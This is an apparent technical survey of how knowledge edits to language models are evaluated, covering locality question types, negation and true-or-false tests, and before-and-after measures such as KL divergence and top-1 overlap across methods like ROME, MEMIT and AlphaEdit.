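Later edits can also disturb facts that nobody edited, and the standard locality questions test only a few kinds of unedited facts. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York, the locality question in ZsRE would be about something unrelated, and one in CounterFact might be about where the Louvre is. Neither dataset has questions about anything else to do with the Eiffel Tower.

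This is a serious gap for locate-then-edit methods, whose side effects spread through overlapping subject keys. The Louvre's key may overlap only slightly with the Eiffel Tower's, but "The colour of the Eiffel Tower is" produces nearly the same key as the edit prompt, so it receives nearly all of the change. The answer stays right only if the later layers use the new value as a fact about location rather than as a general push towards "New York". AlphaEdit's projection can't keep the change away from this prompt, because the edit has to change the output for nearly the same key.

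### Types of locality question

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts locality questions by what they share with the edit. The first four rows below follow that scheme, and the last two come from other studies.

| Shared with the edit | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 |
| Relation and original answer | The Louvre is located in | Paris |
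| Subject | The colour of the Eiffel Tower is | Brown |
| New answer | New York is in the country of | The United States |
| Relation and original answer, after the edit statement | The Eiffel Tower is in New York. The Louvre is located in | Paris |
| Subject and relation, negated | The Eiffel Tower is not located in | Anything but New York |

Another type applies only to relations with several right answers. An edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling should not erase the siblings he already had.

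The names of these types can mean different things in different datasets. "Relation specificity" refers to prompts about the same subject with another relation in RippleEdits, but about the same relation with another subject in UniEdit. UniEdit's overview of older datasets lists RippleEdits as covering relation specificity, apparently because of the shared name. According to the same overview, none of the ten older datasets includes prompts about the new answer.

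Some facts are linked to the edit by inference, and a tester has to sort these before using them as locality prompts. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), giving Prince a new sibling should also change the answers to two other questions: what Prince's sibling does for a living, and who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is, since Prince founded it. These questions test generalization, so counting a changed answer as damage would penalize a method for generalizing correctly. When the edit is false, some linked questions have no right answer, and it is best to leave them out. For example, if the Eiffel Tower stands in New York, nobody can say which river it overlooks.

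### Putting the edit statement in front

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, noticed that mentioning an edited subject could make a model complete an unrelated prompt incorrectly. After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT-2 medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. They called this problem "loud facts".

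They built a test for it, CounterFact+, by placing the edit statement before each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt became "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", where the right answer is still French. They made each edit in a fresh copy of the model and counted how often the right answer was more probable than the one the edit introduced. Fine-tuning here means the capped, one-layer version.

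| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Unedited | 75% | 46% | 29 |
| GPT-2 medium | Fine-tuning | 52% | 21% | 31 |
| GPT-2 medium | ROME | 72% | 11% | 61 |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 78% | 52% | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 71% | 38% | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% | 62 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% | 45 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 83% | 63% | 20 |
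| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. On GPT-J, this decline accounts for about 20 points of each drop. Editing then lowered the score by about 26 points with ROME, 22 with MEMIT and 5 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning ranked last or joint last on CounterFact but first on CounterFact+. Part of its advantage may come from weaker edits, since this form of fine-tuning often fails on reworded prompts.

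These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from single edits to small, old models, but newer models have the same problem. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 1,683 facts on models with up to 20 billion parameters, and added questions about the edited subject. It compared the two probabilities in the same way, again with one edit at a time.

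| Model | Method | Neighbourhood prompt | Edit statement in front | Same subject, other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 87.2% | 64.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 82.2% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Unedited | 80.6% | 58.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME | 72.7% | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | MEMIT | 77.5% | 16.2% | 35.2% |

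With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, a single edit lowered the score by less than 5 points on neighbourhood prompts but by 75 points on other questions about the same subject. These scores only compare two probabilities, but the probabilities themselves suggest that an edited model would often write the new answer. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer had an average probability of 48.4% on same-subject questions, while the right answer had 3.3%.

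As a safeguard, ROME's search for the new value penalizes changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "Eiffel Tower is a". One short phrase evidently doesn't protect everything the model knows about the subject.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. After an edit, some attention heads gave far too much weight to the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one task and 90% on the other. The researchers then changed the editing step to penalize this shift in attention. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the penalty raised the same-subject score from 17.4% to 35.4% and the score on prompts preceded by the edit statement from 30.6% to 45.6%, while generalization fell by less than a point.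 So the damage is partly avoidable, but the same-subject score was still far below the unedited model's 92.7%.

Results on RippleEdits suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7b edited with ROME scored 93.5% on locality in CounterFact, but only 29.9% on same-subject questions from RippleEdits. It also reports some inconsistencies in RippleEdits and gives no scores for the unedited model. In *SUIT* (2025), which used 100 single edits, the same-subject score was 59.7% for AlphaEdit and 22.0% for MEMIT. When the question used another name for the edited subject, AlphaEdit scored 100% and MEMIT only 13.1%, so MEMIT may have had a more general problem in that run.

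UniEdit reports much less damage, with a locality score of 95.1% for single ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B. It builds each locality question from one of four starting points, chosen at random: the subject, the relation, the new answer or an unrelated entity. If a quarter of the questions involve the subject and all of ROME's errors fall on them, its score on those questions would still be about 80%. UniEdit's edits state true facts instead of contradicting facts the model has learned, and its scoring accepts any answer token among the model's top five predictions. Both could make the damage look smaller.

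Many UniEdit questions also chain several facts together. Chen and colleagues found that longer chains did not make locality questions harder and sometimes made them easier, perhaps because a longer question has less in common with the edit.

### Negating the edited fact

A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and gave every method a record of the earlier edits. An answer counted only if it matched the new answer exactly. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

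| Dataset | MEMIT, edit prompt | MEMIT, negated | AlphaEdit, edit prompt | AlphaEdit, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 91.4% | 53.4% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 65.4% | 4.2% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the edits work as shortcuts that link the subject's last token directly to the new answer, and that the words in between hardly matter. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it.

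On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false statements, the same methods gave the new answer on only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. This doesn't fit the strong form of this claim, because if the edits were only links from subject to answer, "not" should make little difference on any dataset. The paper describes these rates as usually higher than on the other datasets, but in its own results they are much lower. It also describes all nine methods as collapsing on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with MEMIT's fall from 77.5% to 6.2%. It is unclear why the datasets differ. Answer length alone probably doesn't explain it, because ZsRE also has long answers, such as "Illinois Institute of Technology", and has the highest rates on negated prompts.

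More seriously, the study gives no negation results for the unedited models, which may also handle negation badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports similar failures, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". In those experiments, negation usually weakened the model's preference for the wrong answer, but often not enough to change the output. Disabling some attention components largely restored the right preference. So at least some of the shortcuts exist before any editing.

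If every edit that persisted under negation had also worked on the plain prompt, then MEMIT's edits persisted in 71% of cases on CounterFact, 62% on MQuAKE, 91% on ZsRE and 8% on Wiki-Counterfact. The first two figures are within the range for unedited models, and only ZsRE is above it. A rate of 69.4% alone doesn't prove that edited facts behave differently from facts learned in training, though this rough comparison doesn't prove that they behave the same, because the questions and models differ.

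The better evidence for shortcuts comes from the reverse experiment, in which Liu and colleagues used the negated sentence for the edit itself. The model learned to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When they then tested Llama on plain prompts after MEMIT, it gave the new answer on 81.5% of those from CounterFact and 43.6% of those from Wiki-Counterfact. So even on the dataset where "not" worked well in the test question, it often failed to limit what an edit taught the model. The model's weak grasp of negation may also contribute. These results support the view that many edits apply too broadly, but they don't show that an edit teaches nothing beyond a link between two words.

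A proper control would first put the negated edit prompts to the unedited model, which might sometimes write "English" too, because "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English" is true. It would then negate facts that the model learned in training and measure how often the model repeats the negated answers. The pairwise probability score is useless for negated prompts, since a model that retains the original fact should also give "English" a higher probability than "French" after "not".

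### Asking whether the new fact is true

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. After MEMIT edits, the Llama model answered "True" in 64.6% of cases on CounterFact, 64.4% on ZsRE, 60.9% on Wiki-Counterfact and 32.8% on MQuAKE. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the same order, were 37.3%, 48.8%, 13.6% and 14.9%. All of these are well below edit success on the same data, which the researchers take as further evidence of shortcuts.

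However, their rule for excluding cases makes these scores more impressive than they look. They dropped statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, and those for which it gave no clear answer before the edit. The unedited model had labelled nearly all the remaining statements false, so the baseline is close to zero. An edit that only made the model write "English" after a name would not obviously change its answer to "True", yet it did in almost two thirds of cases on CounterFact.

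The rule also slightly understates the methods' accuracy. Suppose the unedited model calls 20 of 100 statements true, and the edited model still calls 15 of those true. Of the other 80, 48 change from false to true. The rule drops the 15 but counts the 5 that became false as failures, so accuracy is 48 out of 85, or 56%. Dropping all 20 would give 48 out of 80, or 60%.

A model that has simply become more likely to answer "True" would also do well on this test. To rule this out, a tester can give it the old statement, that her mother tongue is French, and a statement naming a third language, such as German. The model should call both false.

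### An editor that does nothing

An editor that leaves the model unchanged scores 100% on locality. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al.) tested locality with unrelated ZsRE questions and WILD scoring, and GRACE scored close to 100% in its 1,000-edit sequence.

| Method | Edit success, average | Locality, Llama-2-7b-chat | Locality, Mistral-7b | Locality, Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 40.5% | 7.2% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
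| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 10.9% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Locality averaged 21.3% across all methods, but only about 4% without GRACE, and fewer than one in forty of GRACE's edits worked on any model. Even with FT-M, Llama-3-8b kept almost none of its original answers to unrelated questions.

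These results also show that unrelated questions have a use, since after 1,000 edits the damage was so widespread that they detected it easily.

Averaging locality with the other scores does not solve the problem. UniEdit includes the unedited model in its results, which makes this easy to check for single edits to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
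| Unedited | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100.0% | 65.2% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 100.0% | 83.9% |

The unedited model averages 65.2%, only 9 points less than ROME. GRACE has the highest average of the four, although its generalization is almost the same as the unedited model's. GRACE still ranks first under a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, with 76.4% against 74.7% for AlphaEdit and 57.5% for the unedited model. This is partly because the lenient top-five scoring gives the unedited model about half the available points for generalization. After subtracting the unedited model's score, GRACE gains 0.1 points in generalization and AlphaEdit gains 3.3, while ROME loses 0.4.

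Failed edits can raise locality in a less obvious way too. Suppose a share $s$ of single edits takes effect, each of these spoils a share $d$ of its locality questions, and failed edits do no harm. Measured locality is then

$$1-s\,d.$$

A method with $s=1$ and $d=0.2$ scores 80% on locality, and so does one with $s=0.4$ and $d=0.5$, although its successful edits do far more damage. With single edits, a tester can correct for this by calculating locality only for edits that worked. In a sequence, the edits share one model, so the tester can't easily attribute damage to particular edits. Results for sequences therefore have to show locality and edit success together.

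### A recommended set of questions

General exam questions can't replace questions written for the edits. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), a study of edits that insert free text, found that locality questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, separated methods less clearly than purpose-built ones. A good set for a long sequence would include:

- **Unrelated facts.** Use the same few hundred questions at every checkpoint to detect widespread damage.
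- **Neighbourhood prompts.** Ask each one alone and with the edit statement in front. Add a version with a harmless sentence about the edited subject, so that the model can't fail just by copying the new answer from the prompt.
- **Other facts about the edited subject.** Choose ones that the unedited model answers correctly and that the edit does not logically change.
- **Facts about the new answer.** Where a relation has several right answers, ask for the others as well.
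- **Negated and true-or-false versions of the edit.** Include the old statement and a false alternative, and negate some facts that the model learned in training.
- **Earlier edits.** Besides measuring retention, ask again about the subjects and neighbours of earlier edits, and count how often the answer from one edit turns up in response to another edit's prompt. Include some subjects with several edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests batches of 5 to 10 facts about the same subject.

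As the sequence of edits grows, one edit may change the answer to another edit's locality question. The tester should compare every question with the full list of edits and remove any whose answer an edit is supposed to change. The results should include the unedited model's scores as those of the do-nothing editor. The tester should also report a separate score for each type of question, because an average could hide a 75-point loss on same-subject questions if the other results are good.

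## Comparing answers before and after editing

After choosing the locality questions, a tester has to decide what counts as a preserved answer. Some papers compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, and others compare it with the model's answer before editing.

The two approaches can disagree completely. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues use the question of who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*, for which the reference answer is Hugo Weaving. Suppose the model answers "Sam Worthington" before an unrelated edit and "Vince Vaughn" after it. The reference-based score stays the same because both answers are wrong. If the edited model instead answers "Hugo Weaving", the score goes up, even though the edit should not have changed the answer.

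Gains on some questions can also hide losses on others. Suppose the unedited model gets 33 of 100 questions right, and the edited model gets 8 of those wrong but happens to get 15 of the other 67 right. The reference-based score rises from 33% to 40%, although at least 23 answers have changed.

Papers often use the same name for both measures. *MetaKE* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) give the same formula for specificity on ZsRE. But *MetaKE* compares the edited model's answer with the model's top choice before editing, while the other paper compares it with the dataset's answer.

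The unedited model's score usually shows which measure a paper used, because it is 100% by definition in a before-and-after comparison. Without it, the edited model's score can be very hard to interpret. Suppose a paper reports 11% locality for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 1,000 CounterFact edits. If locality means agreement with the model's earlier answers, the edits changed almost nine answers in ten. If it means an exact match with the dataset's answers, the edits may have changed very little, because Liu and colleagues found that the unedited model scores only about 15% on that test.

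### How the unedited model scores

Liu and colleagues began their study of locality scoring by auditing Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any editing. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from each dataset, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-5 nano judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. They then ran the usual tests separately on the questions where the model's answer agreed and those where it didn't. The usual score below is the teacher-forced token match ratio on ZsRE and the pairwise probability score on CounterFact.

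| Dataset | Free answer | Share of questions | Exact match | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | Agrees with reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| ZsRE | Disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact | Agrees with reference | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% |

On ZsRE, the token match ratio was only 3 points lower on questions where the model disagreed with the reference, so the score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer. Part of the score probably comes from teacher forcing, which gives partial credit for later tokens.

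Exact match has the opposite problem. It rejected nearly all the ZsRE answers that the judge accepted, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, while the reference is just a name or a date.

The 81.2% on CounterFact is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the model assigning some answers higher probability regardless of the question. But a model might also continue "The Louvre is located in" with "the heart of the city", which a judge could mark as disagreeing even though the model has stored the fact that the city is Paris. In that case, the high pairwise score would reflect real knowledge. The 33% and 51% also depend on one small judge model, so I would treat them as approximate.

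### Measuring the change itself

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the unedited model gives to token $v$ immediately after the question, and $p^*(v)$ the edited model's probability for the same token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p^*(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows most when the edited model gives a low probability to tokens that the unedited model favoured. It has no upper limit, so a value such as 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself.

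Top-$k$ overlap is easier to read. If $S_k$ and $S_k^*$ are the sets of the $k$ most likely tokens before and after editing, it is

$$\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}.$$

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, and the edited model then completes the prompt "The Louvre is located in". Suppose also that only eight continuations are possible, each one token long.

| | Paris | the | France | central | Europe | London | England | New York |
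|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

This passes under the pairwise score because "Paris" is still more likely than "New York", although the model would now write "London". The KL divergence is about 0.65 with natural logarithms. "Paris", "the" and "France" are among the five most likely tokens both before and after editing, so top-5 overlap is 3/5, or 60%. Top-1 overlap is zero.

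Top-5 overlap ignores the order of the tokens, so it stays at 100% if the same five tokens swap places, even if the top choice changes. It also gives all five equal weight, so replacing a fifth token that had a probability of 0.1% lowers the overlap by 20 points. Reporting top-1 agreement as well shows whether the top choice changed.

Mitchell and colleagues used KL divergence in 2021 to limit how far MEND's edits changed unrelated outputs. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured it on neighbourhood prompts in 2023 because the pairwise score compares only two tokens and can't detect changes to the others. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that treats the two models symmetrically and has an upper limit.

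### Varying the strength of preservation

To find out which scores respond to disturbance, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varied $\lambda$, the weight on preserving old outputs. A lower $\lambda$ should mean more disturbance. They made all the edits in one joint batch, because in a sequence each update also changes the internal states that the next one depends on. The results on ZsRE were:

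| $\lambda$ | Token match with reference | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.5% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 0.448 | 56.0% | 72.7% |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% | 65.4% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 0.761 | 38.4% | 60.1% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% | 52.7% |

After 2,000 edits at the usual $\lambda$, the standard locality score was 5 points higher than before editing, but the most likely next token had changed on more than half of the questions. Anyone who looked only at the standard score would think that the edits had improved the model's memory of unrelated facts.

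The paper summarizes these trends with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and near 0 if about as many pairs agree as disagree. The paper reports only the absolute value of $\tau$, which is 0.60 between the token match ratio on ZsRE and the amount of disturbance. A useful locality score should fall as disturbance increases, but this ratio rises, so the 0.60 looks like moderate success even though the metric fails here.

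The case against the pairwise score on CounterFact is weaker. On Llama, the score ranked the settings almost correctly ($\tau$ of 0.87 in the right direction), but it changed by only 2.6 points in total, while top-1 overlap fell from 100% to 74.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 85.8% to 68.5% and ranked every setting correctly. ZsRE's token match ratio did badly on Qwen too, rising from 38.6% to 45.8% at the usual $\lambda$ even though top-1 overlap was only 13.2%.

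Using $\lambda$ as the yardstick is a problem. The preservation term penalizes changes in a layer's output, and KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap measure changes in the model's output, so it isn't surprising that these two measures vary with $\lambda$. The experiment shows that they detect disturbance, but not that the disturbance does any harm. Liu and colleagues note that $\lambda$ does not fully determine locality.

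### Ranking ten methods

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods, again with 2,000 joint edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AdaEdit, PMET and EMMET are locate-then-edit methods related to MEMIT.

| Method | CounterFact, pairwise score | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | ZsRE, token match | ZsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| WISE | 83.4% | 97.7% | 39.3% | 53.1% |
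| MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| EMMET | 87.3% | 74.4% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| AdaEdit | 84.1% | 62.4% | 48.0% | 13.8% |
| PMET | 83.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% |
| RLEdit | 49.2% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 1.7% |

AdaEdit and PMET have the best reference-based scores on ZsRE, yet they changed the most likely next token on about 86% of the questions. RLEdit changed it on 98%, and its reference-based score is only 2 points below the unedited model's. (RLEdit's CounterFact overlap is uncertain. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, prints 25.7 where the earlier one has 2.57, so one of them probably has a misplaced decimal point. RLEdit comes last either way.)

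The pairwise score is still worth keeping because it can detect leaks that top-1 overlap misses. On CounterFact, WISE left the top choice unchanged in nearly 98% of cases, but its pairwise score fell by 6 points. This can happen when the new answer moves ahead of the old one in the ranking but neither is the top choice.

If a method's locality is a fairly stable property, a good measure should rank the methods similarly on both datasets. The average $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.10 for the reference-based scores and 0.82 for the before-and-after measures. Part of that contrast is artificial:

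- The published figures can be reproduced only by ranking the unedited model as an eleventh method. It comes first by definition on every before-and-after measure. Recalculating from the published scores with only the ten editors gives about 0.12 and 0.77.
- One of the two reference-based figures, −0.09, compares a pairwise ranking on CounterFact with a token-match ranking on ZsRE, which are different tests. Exact match, which is the same test on both datasets, gives 0.28.
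- Four of the ten methods are nearly tied on CounterFact, with top-1 overlaps between 76.8% and 76.9%, so there are fewer real differences to rank than the number ten suggests.

The gap is still large after these corrections, and it also appears on other models, with averages of 0.11 and 0.62 on GPT-2 XL and −0.18 and 0.72 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily valid, because a measure of how little each method edits would also give stable rankings. WISE, which ranks first on top-1 overlap on both datasets, hardly edits at all.

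Huang and colleagues provide some outside evidence that the choice of measure changes the ranking. In their tests on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had a lower reference-based score on ZsRE than AlphaEdit (17.2% against 31.1%) but a higher top-1 overlap (45.1% against 32.4%). The overlap figures come from a sample of 200 edit requests, while the reference-based scores come from 2,000. If the model also received fewer edits in the overlap test, that could explain part of the reversal.

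### When a changed token means a lost fact

My main doubt about the ZsRE results is that a different first token may only mean a different way of starting the answer. Unedited Llama rarely opens with the answer, judging by its 0.5% exact match on questions where it agreed with the reference. Thousands of edits with short answers may train it to skip the introduction. If it used to write "The Wave Hill walk-off ended in 1975" and now writes "1975", top-1 overlap counts this as a change even though the fact is intact.

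The exact-match scores fit this explanation. On ZsRE they rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.2% after MEMIT at the usual $\lambda$, as we would expect if more answers now began with the name or date. So the share of facts lost is probably well below the 56% of questions whose first token changed, but nobody has measured how far below.

Such a change is avoidable, though. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* proposes MEMIT+FE, a version of MEMIT that finds the target state at the first edited layer, then runs the model forward to get the targets for the other edited layers. On ZsRE, it left 75.6% of first tokens unchanged, compared with 45.3% for ordinary MEMIT, and more of its edits succeeded.

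Researchers could separate the effect of answer format from the effect of new facts by "editing in" 2,000 short answers that the model already believes. Any change in the first tokens then couldn't come from new facts. A simpler precaution is to instruct both the original and edited models to reply with only a name or a date, so that the first token is usually part of the answer.

First-token measures can also miss real losses. Answers naming two different people called John can start with the same token, and so can two answers that begin with "the". Mitchell and colleagues explain that an exact KL divergence over whole answers quickly becomes impractical to compute, because it has to cover every possible answer. They instead average the divergence over the tokens of the reference answer, which brings back teacher forcing. A tester could feed both models the unedited model's saved answer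 in place of the reference answer. This would still supply the earlier tokens, but the unedited model would have chosen them.

To count lost facts directly, a tester needs both the reference answer and the earlier answer. Huang and colleagues do this with what they call the negative ripple rate. For a set $Q$ of questions whose answers should stay the same, with reference answers $o_q$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q)=o_q\ \text{and}\ f^*(q)\neq o_q\big],$$

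where $f$ is the unedited model and $f^*$ the edited one. With single edits to GPT-J, and questions about facts close to the edit, the rate ranged from 54% to 71% across five methods.

The formula divides by all the questions, including those the unedited model got wrong. If the model answered 80% of the questions correctly before editing and the rate is 65%, then 81% of its correct answers became wrong. Dividing by the number of questions it originally answered correctly gives that figure directly, and makes it easier to compare models that had different accuracy before editing.

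### What changes over thousands of edits

Because Liu and colleagues tested only joint batches, their study doesn't show how these measures behave as edits accumulate. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured both token agreement and KL divergence after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their locality score is the share of teacher-forced predictions that match the unedited model's.

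| Method | Edit success | Locality | KL divergence on locality prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4% | 1.0% | 13.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 15.8% | 4.8 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 6.4% | 4.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 1.9% | 10.1 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 44.8% | 1.1 |

AlphaEdit's KL divergence was 0.63 after 2,000 joint edits in the study by Liu and colleagues, and 4.8 here after 3,000 edits in sequential batches of 100. The settings differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that results from one joint batch can greatly understate the damage from sequential edits.

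LocFT-BF, from *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, is a tuned version of fine-tuning that cycles through all the edits. Its edit success is almost perfect, but it changed 98% of the predictions on neighbourhood prompts. On ZsRE it left 51.2% of predictions unchanged, so the damage depends heavily on the dataset. KLOD also cycles through the edits, with added penalties for changing the probabilities of other tokens, so neither result comes from applying the edits strictly one after another.

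Editing can also damage unrelated predictions long before the edits themselves start to fail. When Jeong and colleagues used FT-M to apply CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one at a time, edit success was still 100% after 500 edits, but locality was down to 1.5%. By 3,000 edits, success had fallen to 0.7%.

With KLOD's preservation penalties switched off, 98.0% of predictions on CounterFact's locality prompts changed. Of all predictions, 19.0% changed to a token from the corresponding edit's new answer, and 79.0% changed to something else. On ZsRE, 49.1% of predictions changed, but less than 0.1% changed to the new answer. A test that looks only for the new answer would therefore miss most of the changes. Some of the other changes could be to answers from the other 2,999 edits, which this analysis doesn't count separately.

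### Choosing and combining the measures

The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|
| Detect small disturbances, or tune $\lambda$ | KL divergence |
| Count how often the likeliest next token changes | Top-1 overlap |
| Detect the new answer leaking into neighbouring facts | Pairwise probability score, plus a count of changes to the new answer |
| Count lost facts | Free generation, marked against the reference, on questions the unedited model got right |
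| Estimate how accurate the edited model will be for users | Free generation, marked against the reference, on all questions |

Like any locality score, the before-and-after measures need an edit success score beside them. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* reports them alongside exact-match accuracy in free generation. After 2,000 joint ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its results included:

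| Method | Edit success, free generation | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 2.0% | 53.1% | 1.75 |
| RLEdit | 47.6% | 1.7% | 3.51 |
| MEMIT | 82.0% | 45.3% | 0.60 |
| MEMIT+FE | 93.0% | 75.6% | 0.09 |

WISE has a higher top-1 overlap than MEMIT, but only 2% of WISE's edits worked. MEMIT+FE is better than MEMIT on all three measures, so a reader can prefer it without weighing locality against edit success.

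For a long sequence of edits, I would save three things for each locality question before the first edit: the model's full answer, its next-token probabilities, and whether the answer matches the reference. At each checkpoint, I would ask the same questions with the same prompt and sort the freely generated answers into five groups: still right, right before but wrong now, wrong before but right now, wrong both times with the same answer, and wrong both times with different answers. A large KL divergence between the saved and new probabilities, with few answers that went from right to wrong, suggests a change in style or confidence. If more answers went from wrong to right, I would check the answer format before calling it an improvement.

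Each checkpoint should be compared with the original model, even late in the sequence. If a different 3% of the answers change at each of 20 checkpoints, every checkpoint will agree with the one before it on 97% of answers, but the last will agree with the original model on only 40%.

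## Testing general ability as edits accumulate

Locality questions test recall of short facts, but people also use language models to solve problems, translate and summarize. To measure these general abilities, testers run ordinary benchmarks on the model before editing and again as edits accumulate.

### Why locality can't stand in for skills

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two single edits to GPT-2 XL for which locality was a misleading guide to general ability. One changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was perfect, but the model's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 54.6% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%. The other edit moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, and PIQA accuracy stayed at 70.8% even though locality was zero. A locality score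 for one edit is based on very few questions, so some of this mismatch is noise.

The mismatch can also appear after thousands of edits. Jeong and colleagues used LocFT-BF to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which changed 98% of the model's predictions on neighbourhood prompts. In a separate run with the same model, dataset and number of edits, Yang, Tang and colleagues, who designed the method, found that the average score on five ability tasks fell only from 57.3% to 57.1%.

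Locality and general ability often fall together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND one edit at a time and found that models with low locality also did badly on reasoning, summarization, question answering and inference. But both scores fall as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if they were unrelated among models with the same number of edits.

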